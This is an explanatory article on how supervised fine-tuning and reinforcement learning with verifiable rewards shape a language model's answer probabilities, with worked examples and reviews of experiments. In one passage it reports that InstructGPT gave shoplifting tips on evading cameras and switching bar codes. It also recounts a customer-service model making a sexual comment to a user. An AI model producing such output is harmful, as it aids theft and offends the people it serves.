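# Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on prompts with correct answers

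## Pre-trained models, prompts and correct answers

A large language model is a program that predicts text. Its developers train it in two broad phases. In pre-training, they run it over trillions of words of crawled web text, code and scientific papers, and adjust its parameters (the numbers that training can change) to make it better at predicting what comes next. In post-training, they train the same model on prompts for which someone can say what a correct answer is, such as a sum to calculate, a theorem to prove or a dangerous request to refuse.

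*Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Zhang et al., 2026) distinguishes the two dominant post-training methods by where the training text comes from. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to reproduce answers that someone else supplies. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes its own answers, a reward scores each one, and training raises the probability of those that score well. Both methods change the model's probability distribution over answers.

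### Tokens and the probability of an answer

A model handles text as tokens, which are short strings such as a common word, a fragment of a rare one, a digit or two, or a punctuation mark. Given any text, the model computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. These probabilities sum to 1 and form the next-token distribution. To produce an answer, software draws a token from this distribution, appends it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. It stops when it draws a special token that marks the end.

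The probability of a whole answer follows by multiplication. Write x for the prompt and y₁, y₂, …, y_T for the tokens of the answer. Then, as Zhao, Wang and colleagues set out in *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026),

π(y | x) = π(y₁ | x) × π(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × π(y_T | x, y₁, …, y_T₋₁)

Suppose the prompt is "What is 17 + 25?" and the answer is "It is 42." The model gives "It" a probability of 0.5 as the first token, then gives "is" 0.9, "42" 0.8, the full stop 0.9 and the end marker 0.9. The probability of the whole answer is the product, 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 0.29. Long answers have very low probabilities even when each token is very likely. For example, an answer of 1,000 tokens, each with probability 0.99, has a probability of about 1 in 23,000. People therefore usually work with logarithms, which turn the product into a sum.

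Each factor also depends on all the tokens before it. If the model writes "43" instead of "42", it continues from that mistake, so a small shift at one token can change the rest of the answer.

### What a base model does with a question

A base model is a model that has been pre-trained but not yet trained further. It has learned to continue text as a web page might, so it may follow a question with an answer or, as in a quiz, with another question. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) gives the example of a base model that continues "What is the capital of France?" with questions about the capitals of Germany and Italy. He also includes a real sample from Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large model from Meta. Given the opening words of a sentence about who was US president in 2006, the model correctly continued with George W. Bush, then produced irrelevant text about the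 governor of Florida, plant breeders' rights and the calendar for 2009.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) includes a set of such samples in its comparison of GPT-3, a base model, with InstructGPT, the version OpenAI trained to follow instructions. GPT-3 responds to a request in French for a story about a time-travelling frog by writing three more story requests. It responds to a question about a piece of code by writing four multiple-choice options without picking one. Asked to turn a recipe into a shopping list, it writes the next step of the recipe. But when it is given a news article followed by three numbered questions, it writes three numbered answers, presumably because little else would fit that layout.

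These samples make the base model look worse than it is. The researchers chose the prompts, but not the outputs, to illustrate certain behaviours, and they had not prompted GPT-3 to answer questions, for instance by placing a few solved examples before the question. They note that GPT-3 answers the code question about half the time. Human judges preferred InstructGPT's output to plain GPT-3's in 85% of comparisons, and in 71% when GPT-3 had solved examples in its prompt. Some of the gap therefore arose because plain GPT-3's prompt didn't make it clear that an answer should come next.

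Post-training gets a model to answer prompts partly through formatting. Lambert describes how a chat template wraps every message in special tokens that mark whose turn it is, and ends the prompt with a marker that opens the assistant's turn. The trained model still only continues text, but it was trained on many examples in which an answer follows that marker.

### Two kinds of prompt-answer pair, and preference data

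A correct answer used for training can be either a full answer for the model to imitate or a reference result. A verifier (a program, a model or a person) checks the model's output against the reference result.

| Prompt | Full answer to imitate | Reference result to check against |
|---|---|---|
| What is 17 + 25? | "17 + 20 is 37, and 5 more makes 42. The answer is 42." | 42 |
| Prove that the sum of two odd integers is even. | "Write them as 2a + 1 and 2b + 1. Their sum is 2(a + b + 1), which is even." | The statement to prove, which a proof-checking program or a human marker holds against the submitted proof |
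| How do I open my neighbour's front door without a key? | "I can't help with getting into someone else's home." | The label "refuse", which a classifier or a person compares with the answer |

SFT uses the full answers and usually computes the loss only on the answer tokens. RL can work with only the reference result. For mathematics, the verifier can be a simple program. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025), a report on a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, uses one that normalizes the model's final answer, compares it with the reference using an algebra package, and returns 1 for a match and 0 otherwise.

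A full answer is one of very many correct strings, and the model learns its wording and length along with its content. With a reference result, any wording is accepted, but so is bad reasoning that happens to end on the right result, such as 42. A full answer can also contain something the model would hardly ever write by itself, as Zhao and colleagues point out for externally supplied text in general, whereas the model learns nothing from a reference result of 42 until it produces 42 at least once.

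Some of the correct answers in the table depend heavily on judgement. Nobody disputes the result of a sum, but a refusal is correct only because somebody has decided that the request should be refused. The InstructGPT team instead told the people who wrote their training data to put helpfulness first. When asked how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught, GPT-3 listed similar questions, while InstructGPT gave tips on which areas the cameras were less likely to cover and how to switch bar codes.

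Preference data, unlike either kind of pair, consists of a prompt with two or more answers and a ranking of them. The ranking shows which answers are better, but not whether any of them is correct. Two ranked answers may both be wrong, or both be right with one better written. Ouyang and colleagues had people rank the answers, and report that the rankers agreed with one another about 73% of the time. Ettinger and colleagues instead ranked answers by which model wrote them. For each prompt, the "chosen" answer came from a 32-billion-parameter model, Qwen 3 32B, and the "rejected" one from a 0.6-billion-parameter model in the same family. They did this because further SFT on the large model's answers had made their own model worse, but training on the contrast between good and bad answers still improved it.

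### Policy, entropy and KL divergence

In RL, a model seen this way is called a policy, which is a rule that assigns a probability to each possible action in each situation. For a language model, we can treat the text so far as the situation and the next token as the action, or the prompt as the situation and the entire answer as the action. Suppose only three answers to "What is 17 + 25?" were possible, and training changed the policy's probabilities as follows.

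| Answer | Base model (p) | After training (q) |
|---|---|---|
| "42" | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| "43" | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| "What is 18 + 25?" | 0.25 | 0.01 |

Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is. It is defined as H(p) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y), where the sum is over the answers. The base model's distribution has an entropy of 1.5 bits, close to the maximum of 1.58 bits for three answers, and the trained model's has an entropy of 0.52 bits. A model that always gave the same answer would have an entropy of zero. Entropy doesn't depend on which answer is correct, so swapping the probabilities of "42" and "43" in the trained column would leave it at 0.52 bits.

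KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler) measures how far one distribution lies from another:

KL(q ‖ p) = Σ q(y) log₂ [q(y) / p(y)]

With the trained model first, the three terms are 0.76, −0.13 and −0.05, which add up to 0.58 bits. With the base model first, they are −0.42, 0.37 and 1.16, which add up to 1.11 bits. The order matters because each version weights the answers by the distribution that comes first. The follow-up question "What is 18 + 25?" has little effect on the total when the trained model comes first, since that model almost never produces it, but it contributes the largest term when the base model comes first, since the base model produced it a quarter of the time. If training had removed the follow-up question altogether and left "43" at 0.10, the total would be 0.63 bits with the trained model first and infinite with the base model first.

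In RL, the KL divergence normally takes the model being trained as its first argument. Jiang and colleagues and Lambert both write the usual objective as the expected reward minus β × KL(current policy ‖ starting policy), where β sets how strongly the penalty keeps the model near its starting point. Ettinger and colleagues dropped the penalty for Olmo 3 to allow larger changes to the model, and report that this did not destabilise training.

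### The order of the training stages

The usual order of stages goes back to InstructGPT. Ouyang and colleagues took a method previously used for summaries and style and applied it to a wide range of instructions. They first fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 13,000 prompts with answers written by contractors. Next they collected rankings of model outputs on 33,000 prompts and used them to train a reward model, a second network that predicts which output people would prefer. Then they ran RL on 31,000 prompts, using the reward model to score the outputs. The prompts in this last stage had no correct answers attached. For the largest model, fine-tuning and RL together took less than 2% of the compute used to pre-train GPT-3.

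Tülu 3, which the Allen Institute for AI released in 2024, kept the same order of training stages but used a check for correctness in the last one. The Tülu 3 team named this method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Lambert, who worked on Tülu 3, says it used about a million SFT examples, a million preference pairs and only ten thousand RL prompts.

Olmo 3 is the successor, and its developers published the data for every stage. The figures here are for the 7-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3 Think, which writes out its reasoning before a final answer.

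| Stage | Material | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | Crawled text, scientific PDFs | 5.9 trillion tokens |
| Midtraining | Selected mathematics, code and question-answering data, some instructions and reasoning texts | 100 billion tokens |
| Long-context extension | Long documents mixed with midtraining data | 50 billion tokens |
| SFT | Prompts with full answers | 2,268,468 examples |
| Preference training | Prompts with a chosen and a rejected answer | 200,000 pairs |
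| RL | Prompts with a verifier or a judge | 104,869 prompts |

The SFT examples outnumber the distinct prompts because many problems appear with up to 16 different answers. People wrote very few of these answers. Ettinger and colleagues generated most of them with two existing reasoning models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1. For one large set of programming problems, they kept only the answers that passed test cases, so SFT can train a model to imitate answers that a verifier has already checked. Mathematics and science account for 42% of the examples and safety prompts for 4%.

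The RL prompts include 30,186 in mathematics, another 30,186 on following precise instructions, 23,110 in programming and 21,387 in general chat. Another language model scores the answers to the chat prompts between 0 and 1, sometimes by comparing them with a reference answer, so about a fifth of the RL prompts have no strictly right or wrong answer. The RL prompts have no safety category, and prompts chosen to teach refusals appear only in the SFT and preference stages.

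The report gives the 32-billion-parameter model's scores after each stage of post-training. On AIME 2025, a set of competition math problems, the model scored 66.2% after SFT, 70.7% after preference training, 72.5% after RL, and 78.1% after the team extended the RL run to about three times as many steps. On PopQA, a test of factual recall, its score rose from 33.1% to 37.0% with preference training but fell to 30.9% by the end of the extended RL run.

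Newer pipelines mostly keep this order and add steps to it. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes another fully open model that follows the same sequence from pre-training to RL, then adds multi-teacher on-policy distillation, in which several specialised models guide the training of a single model on text that it writes itself. Lambert finds this step in several large models of 2026, including Kimi K3, which uses nine specialists, but he adds that laboratories are far from agreed on it.

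Ettinger and colleagues deliberately included instructions and worked reasoning in midtraining to prepare the model for later stages, and the 7-billion-parameter model's average mathematics score rose from 23.5 to 59.8 during midtraining alone. The released "Olmo 3 Base" was therefore already trained on material much like prompt-answer pairs, so comparing it with the models trained from it will miss what midtraining contributed. The team also trained a variant, Olmo 3 RL-Zero, that goes straight from the base model to RL without SFT or preference training. They removed overlap with the pre-training and midtraining data from its RL prompts. This matters because earlier experiments by others, on models whose data outsiders could not inspect, had shown that when test problems have leaked into midtraining, rewards unrelated to correctness can raise scores as much as true ones.

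## The supervised loss and how it differs from the pre-training loss

Each training step lowers the loss, a number that measures how badly the model predicted some text. For a single token, pre-training and SFT use the same loss, the cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually comes next. With natural logarithms, a token with probability 0.9 adds 0.11 to the loss, one with 0.5 adds 0.69, and one with 0.1 adds 2.30. The two stages differ mainly in the text they use and in which of its tokens count toward the loss.

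### The two formulas

In pre-training, the text s₁, …, s_N may come from a web page or a program, and every token counts:

L_pre = −(1/N) × Σ ln π(s_t | s₁, …, s_t₋₁), summed over all N tokens

In SFT, the text is a prompt x followed by a supplied answer y₁, …, y_T, and usually only the answer counts:

L_SFT = −(1/T) × Σ ln π(y_t | x, y₁, …, y_t₋₁), summed over the T answer tokens

The pre-training and SFT losses share one formula, which multiplies each token's loss by 1 if the token counts and 0 if it doesn't, adds up the results and divides by the number of ones. These ones and zeros are the loss mask, which appears in this form in *Supervised Fine-tuning for Geometry-aware Instruction-following* (2025). The mask is all ones for the pre-training loss and has zeros on the prompt tokens for the SFT loss.

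The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) starts instead from the probability of the prompt and answer together, which splits in two:

ln π(x, y) = ln π(x) + ln π(y | x)

Pre-training on this text would raise both the probability of the prompt and the probability of the answer given the prompt. SFT raises only the second.

Take a text of seven tokens, four in the prompt and three in the answer.

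| Tokens | Probability | Loss per token | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four prompt tokens | 0.1 each | 2.30 | 9.21 |
| First answer token | 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Second answer token | 0.2 | 1.61 | 1.61 |
| Third answer token | 0.9 | 0.11 | 0.11 |

The losses add up to 11.62, and the prompt accounts for 79% of that. The mean is 1.66 over all seven tokens and 0.80 over the answer alone. Both means come from the same model and text, so the lower one doesn't indicate a better model.

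Real prompts are also harder to predict than real answers. Chatterjee, Renduchintala and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization*, found that base models gave prompt tokens a lower average probability than the answer tokens that followed. Prompts can be much longer than answers, too. Raschka, who writes teaching material on language models, gives the example of a 1,000-token prompt with a 50-token answer. About 95% of the terms in the loss would come from the prompt if every token counted.

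### What the loss mask changes, and what else changes with it

A masked prompt remains in the model's input. The loss on the answer depends on the model's internal calculations for the prompt, so the gradient (the direction in which to adjust each parameter) also runs back through those calculations, and training still changes how the prompt affects the answer. As Raschka notes, masking only stops the model from being trained directly to predict the prompt, and processing the prompt still takes the same computation.

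The usual reason for masking is that users write the prompts and the model writes the answers. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), counting the prompt in the loss also wastes training signal and can lead the model to memorise prompts. *Command A* (2025) describes masking the prompt for Cohere's models. In *Sam Marks's Shortform*, the AI safety researcher Sam Marks calls training on whole chat transcripts by far the most common mistake he sees in empirical alignment research. He says a friend made it in 2021 with a customer service model. During a demonstration to a potential customer, the model made a sexual comment, which the friend eventually traced to something a user had once typed.

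Conversations with several turns allow more than one mask. If all the assistant's replies are good examples, the loss can include all of them and leave out the user's messages. If the earlier turns only provide context, the loss should include just the last reply. A mask can also let developers put bad answers in the training data without training the model to write them. *Supervised Fine-tuning for Geometry-aware Instruction-following* includes negative answers in its data, each followed by a tag that marks it as not verified. For these examples, the loss covers only the tag, so the model learns to attach it to such answers.

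SFT starts from the base model's parameters and keeps its architecture, but the data change from general text to prompt-answer pairs in a chat template. Developers usually mask the marker that opens the assistant's turn, excluding it from the loss, because software inserts it. They usually include the token that ends the answer, because the model must produce it to stop. In the classification experiments in *Locking Pretrained Weights via Deep Low-Rank Residual Distillation* (2026), the loss includes only about two tokens per example, a label and an end marker, so about half of those tokens teach the model only to stop.

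Developers can also change how the loss is averaged. Chatterjee and colleagues write the conventional SFT loss as a sum over all answers in the dataset, divided by the total number of answer tokens. A 1,000-token answer then has 100 times the influence of a 10-token answer. If developers instead average within each example first, the two answers have equal influence, but each token in the short answer counts 100 times as much as a token in the long one. *LLaDA2.0-Uni* (2026), a report on a model that fills in hidden tokens instead of writing from left to right, says that long answers dominate the first kind of average and that the second kind encourages brevity. The model's developers divide each example's summed loss by the square root of its number of counted tokens, so the 1,000-token answer would have 10 times the influence of the 10-token answer.

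### What one training step does

For each token in the vocabulary, the model's last layer outputs a number called a logit, z_i. A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities:

π_i = exp(z_i) / Σ exp(z_j)

With cross-entropy, the gradient of the loss on each logit is simply the predicted probability minus the target:

∂L/∂z_i = π_i − 1 for the supplied token, and π_i for every other token

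A training step moves each logit against its gradient. Suppose the supplied answer continues with "42", and the model has only three candidates for the next token. The table shows one step of size 1, applied directly to the logits.

| Next token | Probability before | Gradient | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| "42" (supplied) | 0.20 | −0.80 | 0.46 |
| "43" | 0.50 | +0.50 | 0.31 |
| "41" | 0.30 | +0.30 | 0.23 |

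The step raises the supplied token's logit and lowers all the others, with the largest decrease for the most probable alternative. The gradient on "42" is now −0.54, so the next step on this example will be smaller. If the model already gave "42" a probability of 0.99, the step would hardly change anything. One can also write the SFT gradient as a policy gradient, the kind of update RL uses, with a reward only for the supplied answer.

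In practice, a step changes parameters, and the model uses the same parameters for every prompt. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives a formula, after earlier work by Ren and Sutherland, for how a step on one prompt x changes the first token of the answer to another prompt x′:

change in ln π(· | x′) ≈ −η × A × K × G

Here η is the step size and G is the gradient on the logits at the training prompt. K measures how much the same parameters control the logits for both prompts, and A converts the change in logits into a change in log-probabilities. If K is close to zero, training on x barely changes the model's predictions for x′. If K is large, training on x also pushes the predictions for x′ towards the supplied answer, whether or not that answer suits x′. *From Parameters to Prompts* (2025) uses a similar proof for facts, showing that after a step on a question about one subject,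 the model also becomes more likely to give the same answer for closely related subjects.

### Teacher forcing and differently worded answers

Every term in L_SFT depends on the supplied tokens before it. Shi, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Instruction Tuning With Loss Over Instructions*, write this condition out in their version of the formula. Suppose the supplied answer is "It is 42." and the model would write "It is 43." on its own. During training, the low probability of "42" adds to the loss. The software still puts "42" into the context when it computes the probability of the full stop. This practice is called teacher forcing.

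Teacher forcing makes training fast because all the tokens are known in advance, so the model can compute every term in one parallel pass. When it generates its own answers, it has to produce them one token at a time. But with teacher forcing the model gets no practice continuing from its own mistakes. After "It is 43", a good answer might check the sum and correct it, but SFT trains that behaviour only if somebody supplies answers that contain a mistake and its correction.

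The loss also compares strings and ignores their meaning. In the earlier example, the base model started its answer with "It" half the time. Suppose the supplied answer is "17 + 25 = 42." and the model gives "17" a probability of 0.1 as the first token. The loss at this token is 2.30, even though "It is 42." is just as correct. The gradient on the logit for "It" is +0.5, so training pushes down hardest on the start of a correct answer. For a wrong first token with probability 0.02, the gradient is only +0.02.

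Several recent methods soften such updates by giving answer tokens different weights. *PriFT* (2026) describes one of them, DFT, which multiplies each token's loss by the probability the model assigns to that token. If that probability is 0.01, the gradient on the token's logit shrinks from −0.99 to about −0.01 (treating the weight as a constant). ProFit uses the same probability to decide which tokens to leave out. These methods protect the model's own phrasing, but a token may be unlikely because the model hasn't yet learned the fact or step it expresses. Small weights on such tokens would slow that learning.

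### Fitting the supplied answers, good or bad

If the data contain many answers to the same prompt, the gradients from different answers partly cancel. Let p_i be the share of answers that continue with token i after the same beginning. The average gradient is then π_i − p_i, which is zero only when π_i = p_i. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) treats this case for a single token. If 70% of the supplied answers give 42 and 30% give 43, the loss is lowest when the model gives "42" a probability of 0.70 and "43" a probability of 0.30. The loss is then 0.61, and giving the correct answer a higher probability would increase it.

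The same holds for whole answers. If p is the distribution of supplied answers to a prompt, the expected loss, summed over the answer tokens, is

H(p) + KL(p ‖ π)

where both terms now use natural logarithms. The entropy H(p) doesn't depend on the model, so lowering the loss means lowering the KL divergence. The supplied answers come first here, unlike in the usual RL penalty, so the loss rises steeply when the model gives almost no probability to something that appears in the data. The model has to make room for every kind of answer it is shown, including the bad ones.

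The loss is computed the same way whether or not an answer is correct, so developers have to control quality before training. The Olmo 3 team, for example, dropped programs that failed their test cases. Most datasets also hold only one answer, or a few, for each prompt. With a single answer, the loss is lowest when the model gives that exact string a probability of 1, which amounts to memorising it. The formula doesn't determine how the model generalises to new prompts.

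### Experiments on counting the prompt

Developers can multiply the prompt's loss by a weight between 0, which masks the prompt, and 1, which counts it fully. OpenAI's fine-tuning service offered this setting, with a default of 0.01, until January 2024. Its documentation claimed that the setting could stabilise training when answers were short. Huerta-Enochian and Ko (2024), in *Instruction Fine-Tuning*, found no study that had tested this claim, so they ran one. Two other groups have since tested related losses.

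| Study | Weights tried | Models | Training data | Benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huerta-Enochian and Ko | Ten prompt weights from 0 to 1 | Two, with 7 billion parameters | Three versions of one dataset | 13 |
| Shi and colleagues | Prompt weight 0 or 1 | Three, with 6.7 to 13 billion parameters | Seven datasets in the main comparison | 21 |
| Chatterjee and colleagues | 35 pairs of prompt and answer weights | Five, with 1 to 8 billion parameters | Three datasets | 5 |

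Huerta-Enochian and Ko used Alpaca, a set of instructions with answers written by a language model. Its answers are on average 3.3 times as long as its prompts, and 7.8 times as long in a cleaned version. To get short answers, they reversed most of the cleaned examples, so that the model received the original answer and had to write the original prompt. The answers in this third version are on average 0.08 times as long as the prompts.

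The prompt weight had a statistically significant effect only on the short-answer data, where performance rose and then fell as the weight increased, with a predicted best weight of about 0.24. On seven of the 13 benchmarks, masking the prompt completely was almost always the worst choice. Choosing the best weight changed scores by less than two percentage points on multiple-choice and short-answer tests, but by around twenty points on two tests of long answers, where a weight near 1 worked best.

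These results didn't support OpenAI's explanation. Small prompt weights improved performance even though they made the training loss less stable. Huerta-Enochian and Ko instead attribute the benefit to small weights keeping the parameters closer to those of the base model, and to large weights reducing memorisation. With weights up to about 0.1, the models reproduced most of the training answers, scoring near 80 out of 100 on BLEU, a measure of word overlap.

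The twenty-point gain probably overstates what the prompt contributes in ordinary data. In the reversed examples, the prompt contains a complete answer to some other question, so counting the prompt in the loss also trains the model to write long answers. The 0.24 comes from scores rescaled to give each benchmark the same range, so a two-point difference on one test counts as much as a twenty-point difference on another. Each setting had only one run.

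Shi and colleagues compared the usual mask with a loss on both prompt and answer, leaving out only the template tokens. Including the prompt in the loss raised the average score on 18 standard tests by 0.49 to 2.46 points for all seven datasets. Most of this gain came from fine-tuning lowering the base model's score by less. The base model scored 49.32, every model trained with the mask scored lower, and only one of the seven models trained on prompts as well scored higher.

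The effect was larger on AlpacaEval 1.0, which measures how often a judge model prefers the trained model's answer to an older OpenAI model's. For a dataset with long prompts and short answers, the win rate rose from 4.42% to 9.78%. For LIMA, a set of about 1,000 carefully chosen examples, it stayed at 33%. In further experiments, the benefit was larger when prompts were longer relative to answers and when the model was trained on a smaller sample of a large dataset.

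Their explanation is that counting the prompt in the loss reduces overfitting. After training on LIMA, the model trained on both prompts and answers had a higher loss on the training answers than the model trained only on answers (1.45 against 1.37), but a lower loss on answers from another dataset (1.17 against 1.32). A KL penalty towards the base model also kept scores on standard tests from falling, but the LIMA model trained with it could barely follow instructions. Its win rate on a harder version of AlpacaEval was 0.06%, compared with 2.58% without the penalty.

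Chatterjee and colleagues varied the weight of the answer as well as the prompt, using six values from 0 to 1 for each. Excluding the case where both are zero left 35 settings, which they tested with five models and three datasets, training 525 models in total. The usual setting, with weight 0 on the prompt and 1 on the answer, never had the best average score in any of the 15 combinations of model and dataset. The best setting beat it by a relative 6.55% on average. The gain was under 5% in nine combinations and over 10% in the other six.

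This is weaker evidence against the usual mask than it sounds. The team ran each setting once and picked the best one on the same benchmarks they used to report the gain. Even if all 35 settings were equally good and differed only by chance, any particular one would come first in none of the 15 combinations about 65% of the time. The results on individual benchmarks favor masking, since a prompt weight of 0 was best in 32 of 75 cases even though only five of the 35 settings have it. When the prompt weight is 0, changing the answer weight only multiplies the loss by a constant, which in plain gradient descent is the same as changing the step size. The best setting for Mistral-7B on the largest dataset had a prompt weight of 0, so its gain of 1.57% can't have come from training on the prompt. Chance seems less likely to explain the gains above 10%, but the team would need to repeat the runs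 to rule it out.

The studies disagree about how answer length affects the benefit of counting the prompt in the loss. Huerta-Enochian and Ko found that counting it helps most when answers are short relative to prompts, as did Shi and colleagues. Chatterjee and colleagues found that the best prompt weight tended to be higher when answers were relatively long, with a rank correlation of 0.5. But they had only three datasets, and a rank correlation across three points with no ties can only be −1, −0.5, 0.5 or 1. The evidence on small datasets is also mixed. Shi and colleagues found that the benefit on AlpacaEval grew as the training sample shrank. But in the experiments by Chatterjee and colleagues, LIMA, by far the smallest dataset, had the smallest average gain, at about 3%.

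Two smaller comparisons had opposite results. *Compass* (2024), a report on a model for South-east Asian languages, found that counting only the answer in the loss worked better. It also reports a lower training loss, but that figure averages over different tokens, so it can't show which method is better. Ogundepo, Oladipo and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Multilingual Math Reasoning for African Languages*, trained a model on 30,000 arithmetic problems in nine languages. On tests in five African languages, it averaged 29.7% with the prompts masked and 31.8% without masking. They suggest that predicting the prompts helped the model learn the languages, which is plausible for languages that are rare in pre-training. However, the gap is close to what chance could produce with 250 questions per language, and the masked version did better in English and French.

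Masking the prompt therefore seems safe for datasets with long answers. For datasets with short answers, a small prompt weight is worth trying, as long as the developers choose the weight using examples that aren't in the final test.

It also matters which answer tokens count toward the loss. *Post-Reasoning* (2026) trains models to give a final answer together with a justification. Leaving the final answer out of the loss, so that only the justification counted, raised accuracy for all three models on all three benchmarks, by between 0.8 and 4.2 points. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Token Utility Is Selection-Conditioned*, choose which answer tokens count and also delete less useful tokens from the prompt. The uncounted answer tokens stay in the context and still carry gradients from later tokens. When they kept half of the prompt tokens and counted half of the answer tokens, making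 the two choices together scored 1.66 percentage points higher on a mathematics benchmark than making them separately. When they kept 90% of each, the advantage was only 0.34 points.

### Questions and answers in pre-training text

Web pages contain many questions with answers, and the pre-training loss counts every token in them. The log of the joint probability of a question and its answer includes the term ln π(y | x), so the answer tokens contribute the same kind of gradient as they would in SFT. The SFT formula therefore adds nothing new to pre-training. Developers may also add prompt-answer pairs deliberately before SFT begins, as the Olmo 3 team did in midtraining.

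Chatterjee and colleagues' measurements support part of the objection. Their base models already gave fairly high probabilities to the supplied answers, and standard SFT left the average probability per answer token largely unchanged, except in Mistral-7B. Training on prompts alone, with no loss on the answers, also improved on the base model, on every benchmark except AlpacaEval with the largest dataset and mainly on a test of precise instructions with the two smaller ones. Because this loss never counted the answers, the model can't have learned their content from it and must have had some of this ability beforehand.

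But the two stages fit different distributions. On the web, a question may be followed by an answer, another question, an advertisement or the end of the page, and the pre-training loss is lowest when the model's probability for each matches how often it occurs. In SFT data, an answer follows every prompt and an end marker follows every answer. The gradient, predicted probability minus target, lowers the probability of all other continuations until they are as rare as in the SFT data.

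This change can be hard to see in the average loss per token. Suppose a base model gives the first token of a 200-token answer a probability of only 0.01, because it assigns most of the probability to another question. SFT raises this to 0.9 and leaves the probabilities of the other answer tokens unchanged. The average loss falls by only 0.02, but the model is now 90 times as likely to produce the answer.

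## How a reward for correct answers changes the model's probabilities

In SFT, the supplied answer determines which tokens become more probable. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a verifier's scores determine this instead. One training step on a prompt x has four parts:

1. The software samples a group of G answers, y₁ to y_G, from the current policy π. G is often 8 or 16.
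2. The verifier gives each answer a reward r, usually 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 if it isn't.
3. The software computes each answer's advantage, which is its reward compared with the average reward in the group.
4. The optimizer changes the parameters to raise the probability of answers with positive advantages and lower the probability of answers with negative ones.

The updated model then writes the answers for later steps, so the training text changes along with the model.

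### The policy gradient

The aim is to raise the expected reward,

J = Σ π(y | x) r(x, y)

where the sum runs over all possible answers. With rewards of 0 and 1, J is simply p, the probability that the model answers correctly. A program that checks answers has no gradient of its own, but it doesn't need one, because the reward for a given answer doesn't depend on the model's parameters. Only π does, so

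∇J = Σ ∇π(y | x) r(x, y)

The gradient of ln π is ∇π / π, which means that ∇π can be replaced by π ∇ln π:

∇J = Σ π(y | x) r(x, y) ∇ln π(y | x)

This is the policy gradient. It is an average over answers drawn from the model itself, so a few samples are enough for a rough estimate. The simplest version, REINFORCE, multiplies each sample's ∇ln π by its reward. The term ∇ln π(y | x) is also the direction in which SFT would move the parameters if y were the supplied answer. The two gradients, which Jiang and colleagues write side by side, differ only in where the answers come from and in the reward factor r.

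Subtracting a constant b from every reward leaves the expected gradient unchanged. Probabilities sum to 1 whatever the parameters are, so Σ π ∇ln π = Σ ∇π = 0, and b multiplies zero. But the constant, known as a baseline, can make the gradient estimate less noisy. If a model is right 90% of the time, plain REINFORCE raises the probability of nearly every answer it samples. With a baseline of 0.9, a correct answer has a weight of +0.1 and a wrong answer has a weight of −0.9.

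### A group of eight answers

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, takes the baseline from the group. The older method PPO, which the InstructGPT team used, trains a second network to predict the reward, and this network is usually about as large as the model. GRPO saves that cost. It subtracts the group's mean reward μ and then divides by the group's standard deviation σ:

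A_i = (r_i − μ) / σ

Suppose two of eight answers are correct. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or 0.433. Each correct answer has an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong one has −0.25 / 0.433 = −0.58. The two positive advantages and the six negative ones add up to zero.

| Correct answers out of 8 | σ | Advantage if correct | Advantage if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
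| 0 | 0 | – | none |
| 1 | 0.33 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | 0.43 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 0.50 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | 0.33 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | none | – |

If all eight answers are right, or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the group teaches the model nothing. (The formula gives 0 / 0, which software treats as zero.) Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, prove that with rewards of 0 and 1 the whole update for a prompt is

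σ × (average ∇ln π of the correct answers − average ∇ln π of the wrong answers)

For a given contrast between right and wrong answers, the standard deviation is therefore also the size of the update. It is largest when half the answers in the group are right.

Unanimous groups are common. If the model solves a problem with probability p, a group of G answers is unanimous with probability p^G + (1 − p)^G. Bay and Yearick applied this formula to Big-Math, using 215,608 problems that Llama-3.1-8B had attempted 64 times each. With groups of eight, 44% of the problems would produce no update. With groups of 64, 17% still would not, partly because the model solved 7.2% of the problems every time and 4.0% never. DAPO, a variant of GRPO, avoids empty updates by discarding unanimous groups and sampling more prompts to replace them. This requires extra sampling, and problems that the model never solves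 still produce no update.

### Reasoning tokens and the final answer

The verifier usually checks only the final answer, but the update applies to every token the model wrote. The log-probability of a response is a sum over its tokens, and the advantage multiplies the whole sum. *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) notes that under GRPO, all the tokens in a response share one reward.

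Suppose the model adds 17 and 25 by writing that 7 + 5 is 13 and 10 + 20 is 30, but still gives 42 as its final answer. In the group with two correct answers, the mistaken "13" and the correct "42" both have an advantage of +1.73. If another answer gets both steps right but the last line wrong, each of its correct steps has an advantage of −0.58.

Over many samples, such errors can average out. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) gives a theorem to this effect. Let c be the share of answers with correct reasoning, and assume that correct reasoning leads to a correct final answer with a higher probability (a) than flawed reasoning does (b). With large groups, the expected advantage of an answer with correct reasoning is then

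(1 − c)(a − b) / σ

which is positive. For example, if c is 0.3, a is 0.9 and b is 0.2, the model is right 41% of the time. Correct reasoning has an expected advantage of about +1.00 and flawed reasoning one of −0.43.

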